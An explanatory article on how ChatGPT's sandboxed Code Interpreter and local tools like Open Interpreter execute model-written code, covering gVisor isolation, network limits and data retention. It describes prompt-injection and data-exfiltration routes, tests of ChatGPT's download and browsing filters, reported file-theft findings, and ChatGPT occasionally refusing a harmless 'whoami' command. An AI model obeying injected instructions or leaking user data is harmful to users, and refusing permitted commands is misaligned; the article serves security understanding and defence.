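# ChatGPT's sandboxed Code Interpreter and local code-execution tools such as Open Interpreter

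## How a language model comes to run code, and the two places it can run

Code Interpreter is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that lets it write a computer program, run it and use the result in its answer. For example, if a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, ChatGPT can write a short program in Python, a common programming language, to draw it. When OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023, the code ran on OpenAI's computers, in an isolated environment with no internet connection. Later that year, an independent developer released Open Interpreter, a free program that runs code written by the same models on the user's own computer, with access to the user's files and internet connection. In both tools, the model writes the code and a separate program executes it, and the tools differ mainly in that separate program.

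### The execution loop

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and generates more text. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, the post that announced Code Interpreter, that a model on its own can only "emit text". That text may contain useful instructions, OpenAI added, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another process", meaning another running program, called the executor.

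The documentation for version 0.1.0 of Open Interpreter contains a sample request to plot Apple's and Meta's normalized stock prices. With GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The user types the request. Open Interpreter sends it to the model along with a description of a function called `exec()`, which accepts the name of a programming language and some code to run.
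2. The model generates a reply. Instead of prose, the reply is a structured request to call `exec()`, with Python as the language and, as the code, a few lines that download the prices and draw a graph. So far nothing has happened except that some more text exists.
3. The executor takes the code out of the reply and runs it. (Open Interpreter first shows the code to the user and waits for approval, unless the user has switched that step off.)
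4. The executor collects whatever the code printed, error messages included, and sends it to the model together with the conversation so far.
5. The model generates again. If the code failed because the computer lacked a charting package, the new reply may be a request to install the package, and the executor runs that too. Once a reply contains no request to run anything, the loop stops and the user reads the answer.

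The large vendors document the same cycle for developers who build their own tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists five steps, with the code running "on the application side", meaning in the developer's program rather than inside the model. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states bluntly, "The model never runs anything on its own."

According to Anthropic, the model receives only a tool's description and results, never the code that implements the tool. The model can therefore infer whether its Python will run on a locked-down server or somebody's laptop only from the tool's description or output. Each round is a new request that includes the whole conversation. The model holds no connection to the machine between rounds, and making the executor ignore its next reply is enough to stop it.

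The same model could generate the same code for the stock-price request in ChatGPT and in Open Interpreter, but the result would depend on the executor. In ChatGPT's 2023 environment, the line of Python that downloads the prices would fail because OpenAI had blocked the code's internet access. The same line would normally succeed on a laptop running Open Interpreter.

OpenAI has since built this choice into its products for developers. Its shell tool lets a model issue commands like those a programmer types into a terminal, and OpenAI's *Shell* describes two places to run them: containers that OpenAI manages, or a runtime that the developer hosts. In the managed version, according to OpenAI, the model proposes commands and the platform runs them in isolation. An older tool worked only on the developer's side. OpenAI's *Local shell* explains that the company's servers return the instructions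 without executing them, and that developers are "fully in control of which commands actually run". A developer who lets the executor run every command unread has less control in practice, and OpenAI's guide to the newer tool warns that arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and tells developers always to sandbox them.

The model still matters because it determines what the code attempts. One model may refuse a destructive request that another would carry out, and a weaker model will make more mistakes. But the executor limits what the code can reach, whichever model wrote it.

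### Where the model runs and where the code runs

Anyone setting up such a loop therefore chooses both where the code runs and where the model runs, and "local" can refer to either. Open Interpreter's early documentation uses the word both ways. In its first line, letting language models "run code locally" means running the code on the user's computer. Further down, "local mode" means replacing GPT-4 with Code Llama, a coding model that Meta had released for anyone to download. With the default settings, the code ran on the user's computer while the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

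Each choice has two main options, which gives four combinations:

| | Code runs on a remote computer | Code runs on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model runs on a vendor's servers** | ChatGPT with Code Interpreter | GPT-4 with Open Interpreter's default settings |
| **Model runs on the user's computer** | Code Llama on a desktop, with a rented cloud machine as executor | Code Llama with Open Interpreter in "local mode" |

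Using a vendor's model to run code on the user's own computer is less private than it looks. Willison (2024), in *open-interpreter*, described trying this setup. The program prompted him for an OpenAI key so that it could use GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then generated Python, asked his permission and ran the code directly on his computer. The files stay on the user's computer, but whatever the code prints goes back to the model in the next round, so a program that opens a letter and prints its text has sent that text to OpenAI.

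Running the model on the user's own computer as well removes that channel, since no vendor receives the conversation, but it doesn't restrict what the code can do. A program that Code Llama wrote can delete a folder or contact a website just as easily as one that GPT-4 wrote, and a model that works offline can still write code that uses the internet.

Remote execution also takes more than one form. In August 2023, E2B, a company that supplies cloud machines for AI-written code, offered ChatGPT users a plugin that Tizkova (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B*, compared to the official Code Interpreter "but on steroids". ChatGPT could run any terminal command on E2B's machines, which had internet access. Subscribers could thus avoid OpenAI's restrictions without exposing their own computers to the code. Open Interpreter's documentation similarly suggests that cautious users run the whole program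 on a hosted service such as Google Colab, so that the "local" tool runs remotely too.

The remaining combination, a home model with a remote executor, is a hypothetical example, not a known product; E2B built its plugin for ChatGPT, not for a home model. The combination is possible because an executor only needs to receive text and send text back. It would suit someone who wants to keep conversations away from a vendor but does not trust the model's code near personal files.

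### Sandboxes, outbound access and prompt injection

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can reach. A container is a packaged Linux environment that shares its host's hardware but can access only its own files and processes. Engineers often build sandboxes out of containers, but an ordinary operating system can also sandbox a program without one. A container that holds its owner's passwords and has an open network connection protects very little. In 2023, OpenAI described Code Interpreter's environment as "sandboxed" and "firewalled" (a firewall filters network traffic).

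Outbound access is the ability of running code to send requests to the internet. It is mostly a convenience for fetching data, but requests also send information out. Even a request to fetch a web page can leak a stolen password, because the page's address can contain it. OpenAI restricted its separate web-browsing plugin to GET requests, the type a browser uses to fetch a page, so that the plugin could not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced certain safety risks but did not eliminate them.

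Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because the executor's output is added to the same text as the user's request, and the model generates its next reply from that text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a folder, and one document in it tells the reader to upload the other documents to some address. The model may write code that does so, and an executor without restrictions will run it. Before release, testers whom OpenAI had recruited to attack its plugins found that, without safeguards, plugins could "perform sophisticated prompt injection". The attack doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox, but the sandbox limits what the resulting code can do. If it blocks outbound access, the upload in this example would fail.

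### From plugin to local tool in 2023

The two arrangements arrived within about five months of each other.

- 23 March 2023: OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, at first for what SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) reported as a "small set" of users. OpenAI hosted two of the plugins itself, a web browser and Code Interpreter, and called this stage an alpha.
- July 2023: OpenAI released Code Interpreter as a beta to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT code interpreter for better coding using only natural language* reported that it would reach all Plus users on the web over the following week, through a menu of beta features.
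- 30 August 2023: Killian (2023), in *Show HN*, announced Open Interpreter to the programmers' forum Hacker News as "essentially an open-source, local implementation of OpenAI's Code Interpreter".
- 3 September 2023: Open Interpreter appeared on Product Hunt, a site where developers launch new software, according to Product Hunt's *Open Interpreter* (2023).

The start date for Open Interpreter is slightly uncertain. *Open Interpreter*, an entry in a directory of open-source AI tools, gives 14 July 2023 as the day the code became open source. Killian wrote in the announcement that the tool was built "over the summer", so 14 July may mark the first public code and the end of August the first attempt to find users. The end of August is the safer date for its wider release. Both dates are less than two months after the Plus release.

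Code Interpreter was never open source, although Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* reported in July that it was. OpenAI had described a different plugin as open source, one that searched a user's documents. Open Interpreter was an independent imitation of Code Interpreter, and the project stated that it had no affiliation with OpenAI. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes a much-changed later version that derives from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and runs commands inside a sandbox on the user's machine.

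### The box and the question it raises

AI boxing means trying to make a powerful AI safe by isolating it from the outside world. In a strict version, the AI has no network connection and controls no machinery, and people see only its answers on a screen. It is disputed whether this would contain a very capable system. Code Interpreter's container resembles a modest box, and OpenAI gave a somewhat similar reason for it, that AI-generated code should not have "unintended side-effects in the real world". But the container isolated only the code, and the model could reach the outside world in other ways. In the same March announcement, OpenAI offered ChatGPT a web browser and introduced plugins from outside companies, including Instacart, Slack and Zapier, as a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". OpenAI was choosing which connections to allow and how to supervise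 them, rather than isolating the model.

OpenAI also sold developers access to GPT-4, and they could write their own executors. Open Interpreter was one of these, and Killian advertised it as having no limits on file size, running time or web access. By September 2023, anyone with an OpenAI key could install it and run the same model in the same loop on a laptop, with no container around the code. OpenAI had called blocking the internet "the right initial tradeoff", accepting a less useful tool for the sake of safety, but that block did not apply to code run locally.

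## The isolated container behind ChatGPT's Code Interpreter

Besides blocking internet access, OpenAI limited which files ChatGPT's code could reach, how much memory and time it could use, and how directly it could interact with the underlying machine. Official documentation of the container is thin. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes a large upgrade in January 2026, but Willison could find no mention of it from OpenAI. Most of the detail therefore comes from users who asked ChatGPT to run commands inside the container and show them the output. A model can invent output, but Willison noted that ChatGPT's activity panel displays the commands that really ran and their results.

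### One request, from upload to deletion

The most detailed description of how Code Interpreter handles a request, such as charting monthly totals from an uploaded sales spreadsheet, is *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (June 2024). A blogger wrote it after getting ChatGPT to print the source code of the program that connects the container to the rest of the service. The company may have rebuilt parts of the system since then, but the general description still matches OpenAI's help pages.

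OpenAI gives the user a container running Debian, a common version of Linux. In 2024, its home folder contained a note saying that OpenAI had allocated "a sandboxed Unix OS just for you". The user's spreadsheet appears in a folder called `/mnt/data`. Python is already installed, along with add-on packages for statistics, charts and image processing. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, counted more than 330 of these packages in 2023.

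When the model generates Python code, OpenAI's systems connect to a small web server inside the container, which passes the code to a long-running Python process. The same kind of process powers Jupyter notebooks, documents in which programmers run code one piece at a time. The blogger could see the incoming connection from OpenAI's side, but every attempt to open a connection from inside the container failed, even to the address the incoming connection came from. Results travelled back only over the connection that OpenAI's systems had opened.

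Because the Python process keeps running between requests, later code can build on earlier code. If the first program loads the spreadsheet into a table and the user then asks for European sales only, the next program can filter the table without reading the file again. In 2023, OpenAI said this session would last as long as the conversation, up to an unstated time limit. OpenAI's 2026 help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* still describes a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment", meaning that variables and files persist between runs.

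Printed output goes back to the model. The code saves charts as files in `/mnt/data`, and OpenAI's systems fetch them from there when the user clicks the download link.

Eventually OpenAI discards the container with everything in it. The exact rule for ChatGPT is unclear, but OpenAI sells the same tool to developers, and according to its *Code Interpreter* guide, their containers expire after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then deletes the data, and nobody can recover the files or restart the container, so the developer has to create a new one and upload the files again. The guide recommends treating containers as temporary.

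OpenAI keeps the user's spreadsheet after the container is gone, however. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, uploaded files stay in the user's account as long as the chat does. If the user deletes the chat, OpenAI deletes the files within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons or has already separated them from the account. The retention period for files used in data analysis varies by subscription.

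### Limits on size, time and computing power

The best-known limits of 2023 were 100 MB for an upload, 120 seconds for a single run of code, and a disk that lasted only as long as the session. By 2026 the upload limit had risen and the disk was still temporary, while ChatGPT's allowances of memory and processing power had grown:

| Limit | 2023–24 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one uploaded file | 100 MB | 512 MB, or about 50 MB for a spreadsheet |
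| Time for one run of code | 120 seconds | Still limited, length uncertain |
| Disk | Temporary | Temporary |
| Memory | 1 GB (June 2024) | 4 GB |
| Processor cores | 2 reported (June 2024) | 56 reported, about 4 usable |
| Languages that ChatGPT could run directly | Python | Python, Bash and ten others |

Although the general upload limit has risen since 2023, the current cap for spreadsheets, the files people most often associate with Code Interpreter, is half the 2023 general limit. OpenAI also caps uploads at 80 every three hours and storage at 25 GB per user.

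Willison found that ChatGPT could now run Bash, the language of the Linux command line, without going through Python. He also got it to run short programs in JavaScript, Java, C and several other languages. Python programs could already launch Linux commands, so this adds less power than it seems to.

The 2026 memory and processor figures come from *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment* by the blogger pncnmnp (2026), who examined the container that June with a $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus subscription. The container reported exactly 4 GiB of memory. To test whether OpenAI enforced that limit, pncnmnp had ChatGPT run a program that claimed memory in 64 MB blocks and filled each one with data, so that the machine had to actually supply the memory. The program died after 55 blocks, or 3,520 MB. Other software in the container was presumably using the rest.

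The whole container crashed along with the program. When it came back, the files in `/mnt/data` were gone, including the test program, and a second attempt ended the same way. An analysis that needs too much memory can therefore destroy earlier results in the same session, so it is worth downloading anything valuable before a heavy calculation.

The container reported 56 processor cores, each of which can run one program at a time. That would be a lot for a $20 subscription, so pncnmnp tested it by running several copies of the same counting loop at once. If each copy had its own core, the total time would stay about the same as the number of copies rose. One copy took 0.92 seconds and four took 0.94, but eight took 2.02 and 56 took 14.82. The container could use only about four cores' worth of computing power, probably because of a quota on a large shared machine. A Hacker News commenter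 who appeared to have worked at OpenAI had already mentioned that containers share cores.

OpenAI's machines also vary. Two checks a few hours apart found different processor models, one from a family introduced in 2014 and the other from a 2019 family. A user can therefore get noticeably different speeds at different times, even if the official limits haven't changed.

Code Interpreter evidently still had a time limit per run in 2026, but its maximum is unclear. One of pncnmnp's speed tests, which needed more than a minute, kept timing out until ChatGPT adjusted the timeout.

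Cost explains much of this. Most containers sit idle most of the time, because users typically read an answer and think before asking for more, so OpenAI can put many on one machine. pncnmnp estimated that paying subscribers would need about 6,400 to 10,200 containers at any moment, but that figure depends on guesses, such as an average container life of five minutes, and pncnmnp warned readers not to trust it much. Ten thousand containers using their full 4 GB would occupy about 40 terabytes of memory, so the memory allowance affects OpenAI's costs a good deal. OpenAI sells developers containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB, charging more for larger sizes.

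### How gVisor separates the code from the host's kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, disks and network connections, and other programs send it requests, known as system calls, to use these or to do things like open a file or start another program. The containers on one machine normally share a single kernel, so they take few resources to run, but a bug in the kernel can let code in one container take over the machine and reach all the others.

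gVisor, which Google released as open-source software in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the first. Its main component, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements most of what the Linux kernel does. When Python opens the sales spreadsheet inside a gVisor container, roughly the following happens:

1. Python makes a system call to open the file, just as it would on any Linux machine.
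2. gVisor intercepts the call and redirects it to the Sentry. According to the project's documentation, gVisor never passes a program's system calls through to the host's kernel.
3. The Sentry cannot open files on the host either. If the file is outside the sandbox, it sends a request to a helper process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges.
4. The Sentry returns the result to Python, which carries on without any sign that the host's kernel was not involved.

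The Sentry makes a small set of system calls to the host's kernel for its own work, and the program inside the container does not choose them. An attacker would normally need to use a bug to take control of the Sentry, then find a second bug in the host's kernel that those calls can trigger. The developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. The project's home page, *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, now advertises gVisor for running code that language models write.

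This arrangement resembles a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer with its own kernel, in that an attacker faces two kernels. The two approaches differ mainly in start time and memory use. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service that offers both, gives a start time of less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for small virtual machines, each of which also takes a fixed 130 MiB of memory. These differences would add up over thousands of short sessions, which may be why OpenAI chose gVisor.

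There is strong evidence that OpenAI chose gVisor. When pncnmnp asked for the container's startup log, the reply began with "Starting gVisor..." followed by jokes such as "Rewriting operating system in Javascript". gVisor produces this dummy log so that programs cannot read the host's real one.

OpenAI's developer guide calls each container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", which is not quite how gVisor works, but a virtual machine does seem to be involved. The processor instruction that identifies the hardware runs without a system call, so the Sentry cannot intercept it. When pncnmnp ran a program that used this instruction, the result contained "Microsoft Hv", the signature of Microsoft's virtualization software. The 2024 blogger had also found signs of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the container's network settings. Most likely, OpenAI rents virtual machines from Azure and runs many gVisor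 containers inside each one.

gVisor also explains an oddity that worried some users. A container that asks for its kernel version through a command called `uname` could get Linux 4.4.0, with a build date of 10 January 2016. An unpatched kernel of that age would contain years of publicly known security holes. But `uname` makes a system call like any other, so the reply comes from the Sentry, and gVisor's developers had written that version and date into the software as fixed text. In November 2024 a contributor to the project, thundergolfer (2024), in *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, asked for a higher number, because it had not changed in more than five years and a user had taken it for a real 2016 kernel.

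The developers have since raised the reported kernel version, mainly because some modern software refuses to load if it is too old. In the source code published in May 2026, gVisor's *version* (2026), it is "4.19.0-gvisor". The 2016 date is unchanged, down to the second. Neither version number reveals anything about the host's kernel, so a user inside the container could not tell from `uname` whether OpenAI patches that kernel promptly or neglects it.

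gVisor has limits of its own. Its developers warn in gVisor's *Security Model* that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". If code inside the container can reach a badly protected service over the network, it can attack that service directly and leave the kernel alone. Google Cloud gives its own customers the same advice about databases and other services within reach of sandboxed code. OpenAI's network restrictions therefore do work that gVisor cannot do.

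### Where the security boundary lies

OpenAI's clearest statement of what it considers a security flaw is in the terms of its bug bounty, which pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for reporting one. OpenAI excludes running code inside the sandbox because "this is an intended product feature". Researchers who believe they have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of `uname`, and the terms list the line with the 2016 kernel as a sign that they are still inside. In November 2024, Willison wrote in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that this description was far more useful than the official documentation.

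A developer who had worked on the feature for OpenAI made the same point in a public forum in 2023. He wrote that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was meant to provide any security boundary, and that the container held nothing private, not even the code OpenAI used to operate the service.

This can confuse users, because ChatGPT sometimes acts as if it enforced the security limits itself. When the 2024 blogger asked it to run `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the current user's name, it occasionally refused "for security reasons", but it would usually run the command in a new chat. The refusal was only text that the model had generated, and nothing in the container would have blocked the command. After reading the web server's source code, the blogger suggested that OpenAI could hide the code by running the server under a separate user account, but didn't think this was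 important and found nothing worth calling a vulnerability.

Treating the inside of the container as public seems the right choice. A language model's refusals are inconsistent, and there are too many ways to write a Python program for a filter to catch every harmful one. If OpenAI assumes that any code might be hostile, then it matters much less who is responsible for it, whether that is the user, a mistake by the model, or instructions hidden in an uploaded file. The protection has to come from the layers outside the Python process:

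| Layer | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Running the code on OpenAI's computers | The user's own computer, since the code can reach only files that the user has supplied or that ChatGPT has fetched |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, and therefore OpenAI's systems and other customers' containers on the same machine |
| The virtual machine underneath | Machines elsewhere in the cloud, if an attacker gets past gVisor |
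| Separate containers | Other customers' files |
| Network restrictions, which OpenAI later loosened | OpenAI's internal services, outside websites, and the user's uploaded data |
| Memory, processor and time limits | OpenAI's budget, and other customers' share of the machine |
| Upload and storage caps, idle expiry | Mainly OpenAI's budget |

In 2023, two chats by the same user could share the files in `/mnt/data`. This did not expose files to other customers, but a user who kept work and private matters in separate chats might reasonably have expected those files to stay apart. The blogger tested for this sharing again in June 2024 by saving a file in one of two simultaneous chats, and it did not appear in the other.

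The limits on computing power are partly a security measure. Google Cloud recommends them for every sandboxed container because a faulty or malicious program could otherwise use up the machine's resources and disrupt everything else on it. But the size of the limit is mostly a commercial choice. A developer who pays for 64 GB of memory gets sixteen times what pncnmnp measured in ChatGPT, and OpenAI describes the larger container as no less isolated than the smaller ones. Upload caps have even less to do with containment, since a 60 MB spreadsheet is no more dangerous than a 40 MB one.

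Code Interpreter protects the user's computer mainly by running code elsewhere. A program that deletes every file it can find will delete the container's copy of an uploaded spreadsheet but not the original on the user's laptop. If the user downloads a script ChatGPT generated and runs it at home, the script runs outside gVisor and has whatever access the user's account has.

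## Internet access from ChatGPT's container, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023, it kept the code offline to prevent side effects in the real world. OpenAI admitted that this "limits the functionality of our code sandbox". A user who wanted a chart of public statistics had to find the data, download it and upload it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT also couldn't fetch packages that OpenAI hadn't installed.

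OpenAI gave a second reason in a note it left among the files in the 2023 container. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes part of the note. OpenAI wrote that some limits only guided the model or kept users from breaking their own session, while others, such as the lack of internet access, existed "to prevent you from doing bad things to other people". So the block also guarded against ChatGPT's own users. An approval prompt would not stop them, since a user who wants to attack a website will approve every step.

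The same March announcement gave the model a web browser, which OpenAI had written and could limit closely. The browser ran in a separate service, found pages through Microsoft's Bing search, obeyed site owners who asked automated programs to stay away, and sent requests at a limited rate. A Python program with an open connection can send any kind of request to any address, as fast as the machine allows. This difference probably explains why OpenAI gave the model a browser but gave its code no internet access, though the company didn't spell this out.

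### What comes in and what goes out

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the version of Codex that runs on the company's computers, lists the main risks of going online: prompt injection, malware or vulnerable code, content with restrictive licences, and theft of code or secrets. The first three come from material the agent downloads, while theft happens when the agent's code sends something out.

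If ChatGPT installs a tampered charting package while charting a sales spreadsheet, the package can read the spreadsheet, falsify the chart or use up the session's memory. gVisor and the session limits make it hard for the package to do much beyond that, and without an outbound connection it can't send the sales figures to the attacker. A falsified chart is still harmful, and the user may never notice it. Hostile text works through prompt injection, which leads the model itself to write the harmful code.

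Outbound requests can do damage that OpenAI cannot undo by deleting the container, such as sending a user's sales figures to a stranger's server. Code can also attack people outside the chat, for instance by flooding a website with requests or guessing passwords, and the attack would seem to the victim to come from OpenAI.

Even a download request can carry data out, so blocking uploads alone is not enough. OpenAI has therefore tried several ways to bring in outside material without giving the model's code unrestricted internet access. In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts install what a project needs with full internet access, which OpenAI turns off by default before the agent starts. A tampered package could still do harm during setup, but the connection is normally closed by the time the model reads a hidden instruction.

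### The January 2026 arrangement

Code from ChatGPT first got open internet access by running outside the container. In December 2024, OpenAI added a button that ran Python in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code. A dialog warning that this code "can make network requests and interact with external systems" surprised Willison, who confirmed by testing that it could. The code ran in the user's web browser, using Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside web pages, while Code Interpreter's container stayed offline. According to OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools*, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators decide whether employees may run code in Canvas and what network access it gets by default.

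The container changed around the start of 2026. Willison noticed when he asked ChatGPT for twenty years of air quality data for Los Angeles, and it found an Excel file on the web, saved it into the container on its own and analysed it with Python. He then worked out that code or data could try to cross the container's boundary in three ways, each of which OpenAI treated differently.

Ordinary requests still failed. If the model wrote a Python program that opened a web page, OpenAI blocked it, as in 2023.

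Package installers worked in ChatGPT's container through a proxy, an internal server that fetches packages for it. Python's standard installer, pip, normally contacts a public catalogue called PyPI, and npm does the same for JavaScript with its own catalogue. OpenAI had set both to contact the proxy instead. Willison watched ChatGPT install a joke package that draws a talking cow, and the activity log recorded 41 packages added in two seconds. A setting named `NETWORK` had the value `caas_packages_only`, which fits this arrangement. The settings come from a report that ChatGPT compiled by inspecting its own container, so they are weaker evidence than the installation, which Willison could see in the log.

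It is unclear how much the proxy filtered. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, called the proxies "curated", but their addresses ended in "pypi-public" and "npm-public", which suggests they served the ordinary public catalogues. If so, a hostile package could get into the container about as easily as onto a laptop. Sending data out through the proxy looks harder, because the container logged in as "reader" and so could probably download packages but not publish them. Willison did not report testing this.

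The third route was the `container.download` tool, which fetches a file from a public address and saves it in the container. The model calls this tool directly, so its Python code doesn't make the connection. When Willison had it fetch a file from a server he could monitor, the request came from a Microsoft data centre in Iowa under the name "ChatGPT-User", which OpenAI had given its browsing plugin in 2023.

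| Route in January 2026 | What could come in | What could go out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests from the model's code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Package installers, through OpenAI's proxy | Python and JavaScript packages, possibly including hostile ones | The names of the packages, sent to OpenAI's proxy |
| `container.download` | Public files, including any with hostile code or text | The address of the file, which the conversation had to contain already |

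The restriction on addresses keeps the download tool from being used to upload data. Willison tested it by asking ChatGPT to add extra text to the end of an address and fetch the result, as a prompt injection might do to send out private data. The tool returned an error because nobody had viewed that address earlier in the conversation. He thought this was the same precaution that Anthropic uses in Claude's web-fetching tool, which accepts an address only if the user typed it or it came from a search that an attacker could not have influenced. A site's owner still learns that ChatGPT fetched a particular file, but the model can't add a message to the request.

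Willison also tried `web.run`, the separate tool that ChatGPT uses to search and open pages. A short piece of added text got through, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained his earlier prompts. He concluded that the arrangement was probably safe and wondered how it would fare against a professional. That seems a fair reading of one person's informal test, but the short text that got through is a reason for caution because passwords are short too. It also isn't clear whether the filter reacted to the text's length or its content.

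When GPT-4 was the current model, Tom's Hardware reported in *ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole* that it had reproduced Johann Rehberger's finding that attackers could steal files users had uploaded to ChatGPT. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully closed that hole. In October 2026, Willison (2026) reported a leak that came through ChatGPT's previews of web pages and did not involve the container. OpenAI has fixed that leak.

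Free accounts also had the January features, so OpenAI had apparently decided that package installation and checked downloads were safe or cheap enough to offer everyone.

### ChatGPT Work's open connection

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT for longer tasks, such as preparing a brief or a slide deck. On the web and in the mobile apps it runs on OpenAI's computers, according to a company clarification that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. The desktop app can also work on the user's own machine. As of August, only subscribers paying $20 a month or more could use ChatGPT Work.

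Willison (2026) reported in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, published on 30 August, that code in the cloud version could access the internet. Users could set a list of allowed domains, but the default "appears to be open to all". ChatGPT could copy a project from GitHub, install its dependencies, and use it to interact with other websites. OpenAI had apparently reversed its 2023 tradeoff for these subscribers.

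The evidence for this is good but mostly unofficial. Willison tried the product at length but hedged his claim about the default setting. He also complained that OpenAI says what Work is for but hardly explains what it does. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, also had to work out from the outside how the product works.

OpenAI says more about Work's cloud browser, a separate tool that the model uses to visit websites. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 browser, it can type information into public pages. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT pauses when it needs more information or confirmation. If a site requires a login, the user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the browser, so the model never sees it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that, according to OpenAI, a second model first checks the login request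 for signs of phishing.

OpenAI also signs the browser's requests cryptographically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that website owners can use the signature to verify that a visitor is ChatGPT. In 2023 the browsing plugin identified itself only by name, which any program could copy. The signature doesn't limit what the browser sends to websites.

These protections apply to the browser, but a Python program in the same product can contact a website without going through the browser. OpenAI may well have other safeguards for code. Willison expected the company to point to the automatic review it uses in Codex, but he had not seen an explanation and called the safety of the whole arrangement an open question.

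Willison was worried about a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information to an attacker. Removing any one of them stops a prompt injection from stealing the data, and in 2023 OpenAI had removed the third for code run in Code Interpreter. ChatGPT Work has all three, though Willison did not demonstrate an attack.

Some of Work's other features increase the harm that hidden instructions could do. Each ordinary chat starts with an empty file system, but Work keeps files between sessions in a shared folder, where Willison had 171 subfolders when he wrote. A hidden instruction in a web page could therefore reach files from earlier sessions. Work can also publish websites, which are private unless the user changes that, and run scheduled tasks when the user may not be watching.

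In ordinary ChatGPT, by contrast, Willison found in the same August post that a proxy blocked code from contacting websites, and that the package installation he had documented in January no longer seemed to work. He knew of no announcement. OpenAI might have withdrawn the feature on purpose, perhaps to save money or because it found a security problem, or something might have broken. Willison did not mention whether `container.download` still worked. His post appears to be the most recent public test as of November 2026, so the safest description of the ordinary container is that its code is offline and package installation is probably no longer available.

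Anthropic gives code in Claude's container limited internet access. Willison noted that since September 2025 this code has been able to install Python and JavaScript packages and copy projects from GitHub, but Anthropic allows very few other sites. This access covers most of what a programmer needs to set up a project, but unlike code in ChatGPT Work, Claude's code cannot collect data from an arbitrary website.

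### Network rules that developers can set

Developers who rent containers through OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other software, can set the network rules themselves. The containers behind the shell tool have no outbound access by default. To open them, according to OpenAI, a developer has to get past two controls:

1. An administrator lists the domains that the organisation allows at all.
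2. Each request for a container names the domains that this particular job needs. If it names one that isn't on the administrator's list, the request fails.

A careless programmer therefore can't open a container to the whole internet, and a job that names no domains stays offline even if the administrator has approved some. The allowlist has not always been dependable. In *Responses API Outage*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that network access through the shell tool had stopped working on 26 February 2026, though the user's code had not changed.

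OpenAI also lets developers keep credentials out of the container. If the code must log in to a company's sales database, for example, the developer registers the access key with OpenAI, and the model and container receive only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. A separate program adds the real key as the request leaves, and only if the request is going to the approved domain. If a prompt injection makes the model print every secret it can find, the attacker gets only the placeholder. The model could still misuse the database, since its requests there would carry the real key.

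OpenAI warns developers to allow only domains that they trust and "that attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data". The second condition is much harder to meet. GitHub, for example, is a reputable site, but anybody can open an account there and store data in it. OpenAI's own sample code for the feature lists github.com as an allowed domain. A short allowlist limits where stolen data can go and makes unusual traffic easier to spot, but data can still leak, so OpenAI recommends logging the actual destinations and reviewing the logs.

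OpenAI's newer Agents API, still in beta in late October 2026, has the opposite default. It gives each agent a Linux workspace with outbound access on unless the developer changes it. Developers can turn access off or limit it to a list of 1 to 100 exact host names. A redirect from an allowed site works only if the destination host is also on the list. Developers can also save the settings as a template, and later sessions can tighten its network rules but not loosen them.

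OpenAI does not explain in its guide to these workspaces why the default changed. Agents that work for hours on open-ended tasks probably need the web more often than a program that adds up numbers. In the guide's example, a program totals three amounts in a file, and OpenAI's sample code switches the network off.

| Where the code runs | Outbound access by default | Ways to change it |
|---|---|---|
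| Ordinary ChatGPT (August 2026) | Off | None reported |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud (August 2026) | Apparently open to all sites | A list of allowed domains |
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, then off | Users can switch it on and customise it |
| Shell tool in the API (May 2026) | Off | The administrator's list plus a list in each request |
| Agents API (October 2026) | On | Switch it off, or allow up to 100 named hosts |

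OpenAI limits web search more strictly in its workspaces for hospitals and other regulated customers. These workspaces include the Python tool, but by default they search only OpenAI's internal index, which the company describes as safer for patients' health information. A live web search could send a query containing a patient's details to outside companies.

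## How Open Interpreter ran code on the user's own machine

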